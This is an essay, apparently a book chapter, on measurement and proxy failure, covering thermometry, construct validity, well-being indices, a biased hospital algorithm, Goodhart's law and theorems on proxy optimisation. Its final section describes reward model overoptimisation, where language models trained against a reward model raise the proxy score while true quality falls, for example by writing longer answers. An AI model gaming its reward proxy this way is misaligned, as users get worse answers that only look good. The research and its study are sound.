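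It is also unclear whose value function these experiments find. In Gemma, the evil character's ranking of tasks correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15). But the pattern Gilg and colleagues had found in the assistant weakly predicted the evil character's ranking (0.24), and altering this pattern strongly affected the choices of every character they tested. The model seems to use partly the same internal signal to choose for different characters, while the ranking that the signal represents depends on which character the model is playing.

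## What a measured quantity shows about the thing it stands for

A tenant may know exactly how much a restful flat is worth to her and still not know which flat is restful. Because she cannot measure restfulness directly, she has to decide what to look for, find something that indicates it, and write down a number, and each of these steps can go wrong.

### From the target to the number

Suppose the tenant's target, what she wants to know, is how well she would rest in a flat. She defines a narrower concept that she can measure, the median sound level in the bedroom between 11 pm and 7 am. She uses a phone app as an indicator of that sound level and writes 38 decibels in her notes.

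| Step | In the tenant's case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From target to defined concept | Rest becomes the median sound level at night | Six lorries wake her but hardly change the median |
| From defined concept to indicator | The sound level becomes a reading on a phone | The microphone misses a low hum |
| From indicator to recorded number | The reading becomes 38 in her notes | She measures on a public holiday, or writes 33 |

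Even with a better microphone and more careful notes, the median would not show how much the lorries disturb her sleep. It could be exactly 38 decibels, and the lorries would still keep her awake.

Repeating a measurement helps only with errors that vary at random. If single readings scatter around the right value by about 4 decibels, the average of 16 independent readings scatters by about 1, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. But if a microphone always reads 5 decibels too low, a thousand readings would give the tenant a very precise average that is still 5 decibels too low.

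A systematic error does little harm to a ranking if it is the same everywhere. A phone that reads 5 decibels low in every flat still puts the flats in the right order. The order can change if the error differs from flat to flat, for example because only one of them has the hum that the phone doesn't pick up. The error also varies in pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that they are less accurate for some racial groups than others because of differences in skin. Taking more readings from every patient would not correct comparisons between patients.

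### How thermometers became trustworthy

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how scientists came to trust thermometers even though nobody has ever checked one against temperature itself.

Suppose an instrument maker marks the level of a liquid in a tube as 0 when water freezes and 100 when water boils, and divides the distance between the marks evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, the maker would have to compare each liquid's level with the true temperature, which he could know only if he already had a thermometer he could trust.

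Scientists escaped this circle gradually. They could tell from their own sense of hot and cold that the liquid usually rises as things get warmer. They then used instruments that showed only which of two things was warmer, without numbers, to find events that always happen at nearly the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. This took work because the boiling point varies with air pressure and the type of vessel.

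In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming that any substance expands evenly. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, since a type that gives two readings for one temperature can't be right both times. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, where the reading depended on the kind of glass. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air of different densities. Lord Kelvin later used the theory of heat to define temperature without referring to any particular substance, and air thermometers needed only small corrections to match his scale.

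Agreement doesn't prove that instruments are right, because they could all share the same error. But modern thermometers rely on processes as different as the expansion of a gas and the electrical resistance of a metal, so a shared error would be a strange coincidence. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) describes three features that temperature shares with other successfully measured quantities, such as electric current. The differences between measured values stay stable in controlled conditions, different instruments agree on those differences very precisely, and relying on the scales has often led scientists to new discoveries. The LessWrong user cousin_it uses a simpler test of agreement, judging whether a number is "true" by whether different methods give the same answer.

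Indirectness is therefore no objection to a measure of well-being or intelligence, but the measure still has to pass similar tests.

### Construct validity

Psychologists who want to measure anxiety face the same problem as thermometer makers, because no single behaviour defines anxiety. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a solution in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955). They used the word "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly. Under their proposal, researchers state a theory that links the construct to other constructs and to things they can observe, then check whether test scores match the theory's predictions.

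A theory of anxiety might predict that questionnaire scores rise before an exam, fall after successful treatment and are higher when the pulse is faster. If the scores don't rise before an exam, the questionnaire may measure anxiety poorly, the theory may be wrong or the researchers may have run the experiment badly, and they need further tests to find out which. If many different predictions succeed, the researchers have more reason to trust both the questionnaire and the theory. Better thermometers and better theories of heat supported each other in much the same way.

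The main weakness is that psychological predictions rule out little. Physicists can predict a gas's expansion to several digits, but a theory of anxiety predicts only that scores will be higher before an exam. A questionnaire that actually measured tiredness might pass the same test. Agreement between questionnaires is also weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers. Two questionnaires about life satisfaction both depend on what people say about themselves, so people who tend to hide their unhappiness will distort the results of both.

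Ohnesorge points out that nobody has tested the supposed distances between levels of well-being with stable, convergent and precise measurements. Until somebody does, researchers can't justify treating questionnaire answers as an interval scale, on which a rise from 4 to 5 is as big as a rise from 7 to 8. The answers may still show who is doing better than whom.

### Concepts with no single core

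Temperature turned out to be a single property, but well-being may not be. "A Theory of Measurement" (2011), by Nancy Cartwright and Norman Bradburn, discusses Ballung concepts, named after a German word for a cluster. Things that fall under such a concept resemble each other in overlapping ways but need not share any one feature.

For example, imagine three people whose lives are going fairly well. Ann is healthy and cheerful but has few friends. Ben is cheerful and has close friends but is often ill. Cora is healthy and has close friends but tends to be gloomy. Any two of them share one of these advantages, but no advantage is common to all three.

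Cartwright and Bradburn say that a measure needs a characterisation of the concept, a way of representing it and a procedure for measuring it, and that these must fit together. A single number represents a cluster concept poorly. Researchers can instead report several indicators side by side, which preserves more of the concept but makes people harder to compare, or replace the concept with a more precise one that suits a particular purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether an operation relieves pain can ask about pain and leave out friendship, as long as nobody later treats its figures as a measure of how well the patients' lives are going.

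Suppose two countries have the same distribution of incomes, but in one anybody can compete for the well-paid jobs, and in the other only members of one caste can. Any index calculated from incomes alone gives both the same number, although most people would call the second country less just. A researcher could add a measure of access to jobs, but she would be adding it because she had already judged that access matters.

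### Measures that contain value judgements

Philosophers call a concept such as well-being "thick" because it both describes and evaluates. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2016), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for findings such as lower well-being among people with long commutes. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement.

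Psychologists mostly define well-being in one of three ways: as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. The definition they choose limits what they can discover. A life-satisfaction questionnaire will miss someone who is doing well but complains about everything, and a measure of emotions will miss a tormented artist whose life is going well. More data won't settle which measure to use for the artist, because the disagreement is over whether a tormented life can be a good one.

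The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could avoid such judgements by estimating how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. A psychologist would then say only that, if well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes go with lower well-being. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose the standard. Scientists can't simply adopt the view of the community they study, because its members disagree. They also can't study every view people have held, such as the view that well-being is knowledge of God.

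Nagel could leave the choice of standard to philosophers or voters, but Alexandrova says that value judgements come up throughout the research, such as when someone studying children has to decide what counts as healthy parental involvement. Alexandrova adds that scientists learn about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists think attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

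Nagel's "if" still seems a good way to report results, because readers who reject the standard can see that the finding doesn't answer their question. But a government with three such findings, one for each definition, has to decide which to act on.

Alexandrova worries that researchers will impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or will not notice that they are making a value judgement. She reports that an economist at the UK Treasury told a civil servant, "Cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She proposes that researchers state their value judgements openly, check whether disagreement about those judgements would change their results, and consult the people concerned.

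*Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence is a thick concept too, and that disputes over how to measure it in people were unavoidably disputes about values. It extends the argument to benchmarks, the sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems. Someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. Developers then build systems that do well on those tasks, which can entrench the original choices.

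Ohnesorge counts a choice in designing a measure as value-laden only if the evidence doesn't settle it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit has no such consequences, so it isn't value-laden. But measuring a purely descriptive quantity can still require a value-laden choice. For example, researchers can assign the carbon emissions from making a product to the country that produced it or to the country that consumed it, and the choice may change which countries governments blame.

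### One number for well-being

The British government's Wellby is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If a new park raised the satisfaction of 1,000 residents by half a point for two years, it would produce 1,000 Wellbys. This sum treats a rise from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 8 to 9. Ohnesorge says nobody has properly tested this kind of assumption.

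Alexandrova (2022), in *Why public policy shouldn't be guided by master numbers*, reports that defenders of the Wellby expect problems with the ratings to disappear in large samples. A large sample can average out the effect of some people being in a bad mood on the day of the survey, but it doesn't correct the bias if people in one region habitually give lower ratings to equally good lives.

Alexandrova's main objection would remain even if the ratings were perfect. She imagines a town considering a public library, with evidence that it would make residents better informed but harm their mental health. An expert could give the town a single estimate in Wellbys, and the council would never have to discuss which effect matters more. But the residents rated their satisfaction with life, not what their town should prioritise. She would rather have several indicators and a political debate.

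The council must still decide whether to build the library, so it will rank the two plans whichever method it uses. Councillors who use separate indicators have to defend their ranking in public, whereas they can present it as a finding if they use a single total.

People are more tempted to use a single number when they compare countries. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. *Between Thickness and Comparability*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that the ladder does not specify what people should take into account when they choose a rung. The report uses six other factors to explain the answers, not to define well-being. The abstract recommends adding a few explicit dimensions of well-being and showing them side by side, and accepts that this would make countries somewhat harder to compare.

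### Designing measures with the people they affect

If a measure has to contain value judgements, someone must decide whose to use. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian describe three options. Scientists can turn a word such as "well-being" into a technical term and drop its evaluative meaning, make the value judgement themselves, or leave it to a legitimate political process. Alexandrova and Fabian favour the political process, especially when governments will use the results, because the measure may change the lives of people who had no say in it. They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, whose staff and beneficiaries helped define "thriving" and choose the questions for measuring it.

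Ohnesorge thinks this proposal overlooks how hard it is to create a quantitative scale. Physicists sometimes needed centuries to develop one that passed empirical tests. If different groups define well-being according to their own values, each definition needs a working scale, and he sees no evidence that there are so many ways to develop one. Projects like the one with Turn2us show that people can design a questionnaire together, but not that its scores measure how far apart people are in well-being.

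His counterexample is the measurement of earthquakes. Early seismologists used intensity scales, such as the ten-level Rossi–Forel scale, whose criteria included both instrument readings and "general panic". One earthquake has different intensities in different places. Residents reported what they had felt and seen, and maps of these reports helped show which areas were dangerous. The scales reflected what people cared about, but the steps between levels had no fixed size, and different criteria sometimes indicated different levels for the same earthquake at the same place.

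In 1935 Charles Richter introduced a scale that gives each earthquake a single magnitude:

M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d)),

where A is the largest movement on an instrument's trace at distance d from the earthquake's epicentre, and A₀(d) is the movement that a standard small earthquake would produce at the same distance. If the movement is 1,000 times the standard one, the magnitude is 3, and if it is 10,000 times the standard one, the magnitude is 4. Seismologists later measured an earthquake's moment, which is the area of the fault that slipped, multiplied by how far it slipped and by the rigidity of the rock. Moment has a clear physical meaning, and different instruments give consistent values for it.

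To get this far, seismologists had to change what they meant by the size of an earthquake, from its effects on people to what happens at its source. The new numbers were of little use for mapping danger, and in this century seismologists revived intensity scales based on the public's reports. Ohnesorge concludes that scientists will often have to choose between successful quantification and respecting the values of the people affected.

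The example shows that a successful scale may measure something other than what people first cared about. But it is a single case, and seismologists could safely redefine "size" because they could still study damage separately. If psychologists redefined well-being as something easier to measure, they might no longer track what they set out to improve. Ohnesorge also sets a high standard by counting a scale as quantitative only if its differences are meaningful. A charity that wants to know whether more of its clients are thriving than last year may not need such a scale.

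### When cost stood in for medical need

Hospitals in the United States use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the algorithms are meant to find the patients who would benefit most, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains. Many of them predict how much a patient's care will cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

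Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Using records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, they compared each patient's score with signs of actual illness. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for consideration. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same score.

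The algorithm predicted costs reasonably well, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it did so equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, and cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore treated them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

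In this case the spending figure was accurate, since the hospital knew what it had spent. The mistake was to use spending as an indicator of need. Using need as an indicator of benefit is also open to question. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the programmes are based on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But a very sick patient might already be getting all the care that could help her.

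Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people aim at a measure, but this proxy was wrong before anyone aimed at it. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have reproduced the same disparity. Adding information can make things worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that an algorithm should leave out a factor if, given the other factors, it goes with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the target, or the reverse. Generous insurance might be such a factor, if it raises a patient's costs while keeping her healthier.

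*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* claims that a conventional test of validity would have approved the algorithm, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. But the hospital wanted to measure need. Cronbach and Meehl's approach would require a theory of need, which would obviously predict that equally sick groups get equal scores. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this prediction and found that such groups got different scores.

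*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the results come from one algorithm at one medical centre, but Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm's maker found the same bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients nationwide. The maker and the researchers then tried a proxy that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. The new proxy may still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, though less than cost alone did, because they have fewer conditions on record.

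### Ruth Chang's objection to proxies

Ruth Chang thinks failures of this kind are built into the way people design AI. In a talk at Oxford in February 2025, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she said designers assume they can achieve an evaluative end, such as hiring the best candidate, by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy, such as similarity to the CVs of current staff. An algorithm that does this may mark down applicants just because they don't resemble the people already there. She claims more generally that no non-evaluative proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances.

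She had made similar criticisms before. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) quotes her as saying that machine learning pursues "evaluative ends through non-evaluative criteria". In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), she suggested that algorithms might not capture human values even approximately, in which case even an omniscient God couldn't build AI faithful to them.

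The CV example shows only that one proxy is bad. Chang's claim covers every possible proxy, including those that combine thousands of features, and on one reading it is too strong. Most philosophers accept that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If two candidates were alike in every skill, habit and circumstance, neither could be the better hire. A complete non-evaluative description of the candidates therefore determines which is better, and some rule, however complicated, gives the answer from that description.

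But that rule might be impossible to learn. The philosopher John McDowell argued that the things a value word applies to may share nothing that anyone could describe without that word or one like it. Depending on the situation, it can be kind to tell the truth or to keep quiet, to lend money or to refuse. Someone who had only a list of kind acts, described as bodily movements, might not know how to extend it. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. If values are shapeless, that would explain why a proxy that worked in familiar cases would fail in new ones.

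Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* finds no direct argument in the literature that values are shapeless, only arguments that they could be. But Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* defends the shapelessness thesis against a well-known objection, and Roberts's *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible has to accept the thesis.

Väyrynen's more important point is that shapelessness, if it exists, is not special to values. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects but don't form a group that physics could pick out. Yet a computer can learn from examples to recognise tin openers in photographs, using only the brightness and colour of each pixel. So even if shapelessness rules out a short definition, a good approximation may still be possible.

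Researchers have tried something similar with values. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, describes systems that learn from situations people have labelled as, for instance, harms or rights violations, and says these systems have had some success on tests of moral sensitivity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise allows that language models may approximate evaluative concepts even if nobody can reduce these concepts to observable features. This counts against the suggestion that approximation is impossible, but it doesn't show that the approximation will hold in unfamiliar situations, which Chang doubts.

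Developers also use people's ratings of a system's outputs to adjust it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sharadin points out that the method's success depends on whether the raters judge value correctly. He contrasts a machine that can weigh things with one that can acquire any opinion about what things weigh. A system trained on labelled situations seems to have the same weakness, because it will also learn the labellers' mistakes.

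This is a difficulty for Chang's own proposal too. She wants developers to build small, specialised systems that mostly avoid non-evaluative proxies and process evaluative facts directly. But a hiring system can't observe that a candidate is reliable. Someone has to report it, and the report is an indicator that can be wrong like any other, for example if managers think people like themselves are more reliable. A manager's judgement may well be a better indicator than a CV, because managers can notice things nobody thought to list, but this has to be tested in each case.

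If a proxy must work across a wide range of circumstances, no single thermometer would qualify either. Mercury freezes at −39°C and boils at about 357°C. Outside these limits scientists use other instruments, and they check each new instrument against an established one where their ranges overlap. An employer could similarly check whether the highest scorers turn out to be good at the work, for each new kind of job and each new group of applicants. But someone would have to judge who is good at the work, and the check could be no better than that person's judgement.

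## What happens when a proxy is maximised

A measure can work well until people start aiming at it. A test may predict which applicants will be good at a job, but if an employer hires only on test scores, applicants will practise for the test, and a high score may show little except that they practised. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who came across a version of it at the Bank of England.

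### Goodhart's law at the Bank of England

When Goodhart joined the Bank in 1968, economists disagreed about whether anyone could predict how much money people would want to hold. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to find out. In 1970 he and his colleagues reported a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in Britain, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result to argue against its direct limits on bank lending. If people reliably hold less money when interest rates rise, the Bank can control the amount of money through interest rates, without the limits. The Treasury gave way, and in 1971 the Bank announced a new policy.

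The relationship broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart thinks the new policy itself caused much of the growth by encouraging banks to compete for deposits with better interest rates. At times some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it.

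A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main indicator, stayed predictable. Goodhart noticed the same pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship that broke down most was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. In a joking footnote to a 1975 conference paper, he proposed a law that a statistical regularity will tend to collapse when people put pressure on it in order to control something.

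Broad money was still a useful warning of inflation, even though the link between money and interest rates had failed. It surged before inflation did, which convinced nearly all British monetarists (economists who emphasise the money supply) that it was the right quantity to watch.

Most people now know the law in a broader form. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open research, quotes Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means a number that people aim at, not the thing they care about. This is too strong as a universal rule, since a measure can lose some accuracy and still be useful.

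### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

In regressional Goodhart, anyone who selects for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a city is unlikely to be its best player.

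In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the target no longer holds. For example, an engineer who has measured wind near the ground might use height as a proxy for wind speed. Wind speed relates to height differently above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so the proxy may fail for a very high site.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. For example, if a company fills a windy valley with windmills, the windmills slow the wind, so earlier wind measurements are no longer a reliable guide to how much power each one will produce.

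In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own goals. According to a popular story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, but some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

The cobra story may not be true, but some American law schools have raised their scores in the *US News* rankings in a similar way. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder found that some schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some put students with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time. This raised the school's average score without improving anyone's education. The study is good evidence that rankings change what schools do, but it's harder to say whether the graduates became worse lawyers, which would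 be proxy failure in the full sense.

Yohan John and colleagues (2024) argue that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal. Their examples range from performance metrics to peacock tails. Peahens may choose mates by their tails because a fine tail indicates health, but this favours ever larger tails, which burden the males. John and colleagues suggest that competition limits the problem inside companies, since a company whose internal measures mislead it too badly will go out of business. Competition protects profits, but not necessarily anything else the public cares about. Their examples show that proxies fail in many kinds of system, though a collection of failures can't show how often this happens.

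### Why the highest scores are too high

Suppose a university admits students by a test, and each applicant's score is the sum of her quality and a random error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41.

On average, the top 1 per cent of applicants score 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.67 × 1.41 = 3.77 points. Because quality and error vary equally, half of this comes from quality and half from error, so the admitted students' average quality is only 1.88 standard deviations above the mean.

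| Share admitted | Average score, in standard deviations of score | Average quality, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 2.80 |

The gap widens as the university becomes more selective, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure. But the average quality of the admitted students also keeps rising, whereas random admission would give an average of 0. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* therefore suggests that regressional Goodhart is just an unavoidable result of imperfect correlation and not what the law is about, which is things going unexpectedly wrong. This seems right for the test, since a university that takes the scores literally will be disappointed, but using the test never does harm.

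*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for its likely error. If everyone takes the same test, discounting halves every score and leaves the order unchanged. It can change the order when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one applicant scores 3 on a single test and another averages 2.5 over four tests with independent errors. The best estimate of the first applicant's quality is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Averaging four tests reduces the variance of the second applicant's error to 1/4, so the best estimate of her quality is 2.5 × 1/1.25 = 2, and the university should prefer her.

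Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose 100,000 people apply and their scores match their quality exactly, except that typing mistakes add 100 points to 100 randomly chosen scores. If the university admits the top 1,000, it gets the 100 people with mistyped scores and the 900 best of the rest, and the average quality of all 1,000 is about 2.43. If it admits only the top 100, all of them have mistyped scores, and their average quality is about 0, no better than if it had picked applicants at random.

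*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how likely the measure is to differ very greatly from the goal. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the example, it would be harmful if the mistyped scores belonged mostly to careless applicants who were worse than average.

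### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that include only some of the features people care about. In its model, more of any feature is better, but every feature uses limited resources and has a minimum level. A system changes the world step by step to maximise the proxy.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each has a level, and the true value is the sum of the four levels. The squares of the levels cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and no level can fall below 0.

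| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. It then falls below its starting level, even though the proxy rises throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles in a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise the system could raise the proxy further by slightly lowering an omitted feature and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

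Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof also covers a proxy that people choose only because it correlates with what they want. Suppose a department cares only about how significant its research is, but counts papers because the members who have written the most papers have also done the most significant work. Writing more papers takes time away from significant work. If the department maximises the number of papers, significance falls to its lowest level and the correlation disappears.

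The lowest level of a feature need not be disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition on how bad things get, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the states that our resources allow and that are worth at least that much form a set that includes its own edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. This set is defined ignoring the lowest possible levels of the features. Roughly, if we push the world far enough in any direction, we either exceed our resources or end up with less value than the chosen level. The theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if maximising any such proxy eventually makes the true value as low as we like, provided that the omitted features can fall low enough.

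An example without Compactness shows why the condition matters. Suppose the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the resources allow any x and y that add up to at most 5. Giving up a unit of x makes room for another unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Maximising the proxy therefore also maximises the true value, even though the proxy omits x.

### Neth's correction

Neth argues that Compactness is the wrong condition, and uses an example with only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to levels for which

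2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best achievable state has x and y both equal to log₂ 10, or about 3.32, which gives a true value of about 6.64. Beauty (y) is hard to measure, so suppose the proxy is happiness (x) alone. The proxy is highest when y is 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25. The true value is also about 4.25, because beauty adds nothing to it.

Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. One world starts at (3, 3) and is worth 6, and another starts at (2, 2) and is worth 4. Both have spare resources at first, so suppose the system raises happiness without touching beauty until they run out. The first world ends up worse than it started, and the second ends up slightly better.

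| Starting point | Value at the start | Value when spare resources run out | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Compactness doesn't guarantee that maximising the proxy leaves the world worse off than it started. It holds in this example, yet the world that starts at (2, 2) doesn't end up worse off, because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, that world would end up with about 4.32 units of happiness and a true value of −5.68.

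Compactness also rules out too much, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, we could replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state as before, and maximising happiness is just as bad an idea, but Compactness no longer holds. Whether Compactness holds therefore depends on the numbers we assign to states and not only on which states are better.

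Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their lowest levels, so it can't produce the best state. The example satisfies Minimal Balance because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty.

Actual Balance requires that some feature omitted from the proxy is above its lowest level now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy must then lead to a state worse than the present one. The world at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, since no feasible world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the world at (2, 2) does not.

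Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. The recommendation site's value fell from 16 to 14.1, but the site doesn't satisfy the condition, because if diversity alone fell to 0 and the other three levels rose to 5.77, the site would be worth 17.3, more than the original 16. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that the present is better than every state in which all the omitted features are at their lowest levels. The site satisfies this condition.

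Anyone who accepts Actual Balance for beauty already believes that no amount of happiness would make up for having no beauty at all. The theorem adds only that a system that maximises happiness without limit will get rid of the beauty. This is a useful warning about systems that optimise very hard, but the result concerns the long run, so we can't tell from it how soon the harm begins.

Neth thinks the theorem still poses a problem for cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because both rely on proxies. But a government that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two roads is not directing all its resources towards the proxy, and its choice may well improve things. Neth accepts that proxies can help in the short run. The argument is stronger against a government that pursues economic growth for decades and ignores everything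 the growth figures leave out. Neth also uses the theorem to explain why value capture is often bad, although someone who only glances at her step count may never pursue a higher count far enough for the theorem to matter.

### Proxy failure without a true value function

Actual Balance relies only on the fact that some states are worse than the present one. It still holds under any change of numbers that keeps the states in the same order, so we can say that a proxy has failed without saying how much any state is worth.

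The ranking can be incomplete. Suppose a department maximises the number of papers it publishes. Its head may have no view on whether 200 worthless papers and friendly colleagues would be better or worse than 400 worthless papers and more money. As long as she ranks both below her present department, the gap in her ranking doesn't matter. Raz and Chang can therefore accept this account of proxy failure while denying that, for any two careers, either one is better or they are equal.

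The size of a loss depends on more than how the options are ordered. In the example of happiness and beauty, maximising the proxy instead of the true value loses 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Neth suggests comparing this loss with the cost of finding out the true value and maximising it. The comparison makes sense only if differences in value are meaningful and the cost is measured on the same scale as value.

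The model still assigns a number to each feature, such as 3.32 for beauty, and the theorem assumes that a system can trade small amounts of one feature for small amounts of another. Someone who doubts that beauty comes in amounts can accept Actual Balance as a claim about which worlds are worse but doubt that the theorem applies to those worlds.

Some writers on AI safety object to the idea of a true value function. They say that what a person values depends on how we interpret her, such as which parts of her behaviour we count and what we do when she says different things at different times. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports this, since it shows that without further assumptions, a person's behaviour is compatible with any reward function. If there is no single set of true values, we can't define proxy failure as a departure from them.

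One reply is that assuming true values strengthens the case against proxies. If maximising a proxy is dangerous even when there is a definite right answer, it is unlikely to be safe when there isn't one. But this doesn't explain what failure would mean without a right answer.

Actual Balance suggests a partial explanation. Suppose there are ten reasonable interpretations of what a town's residents value, and all ten rank the present town above any version with the dirtiest possible air. If maximising a proxy that leaves out clean air makes the air as dirty as possible, the proxy fails under all ten interpretations. If only six rank the present town higher, the residents may have no settled answer about whether the proxy has failed.

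### Overoptimisation in language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a separate system that predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested what happens when a language model optimises this proxy too hard. They compared the proxy's scores with those of another reward model, which stood in for human judges. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell.

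Gao and colleagues describe how answer length could lead to causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length. The language model then writes longer answers that are no better. Their experiment used one reward model in place of people, so it measured the gap between two reward models, not the effect on users.

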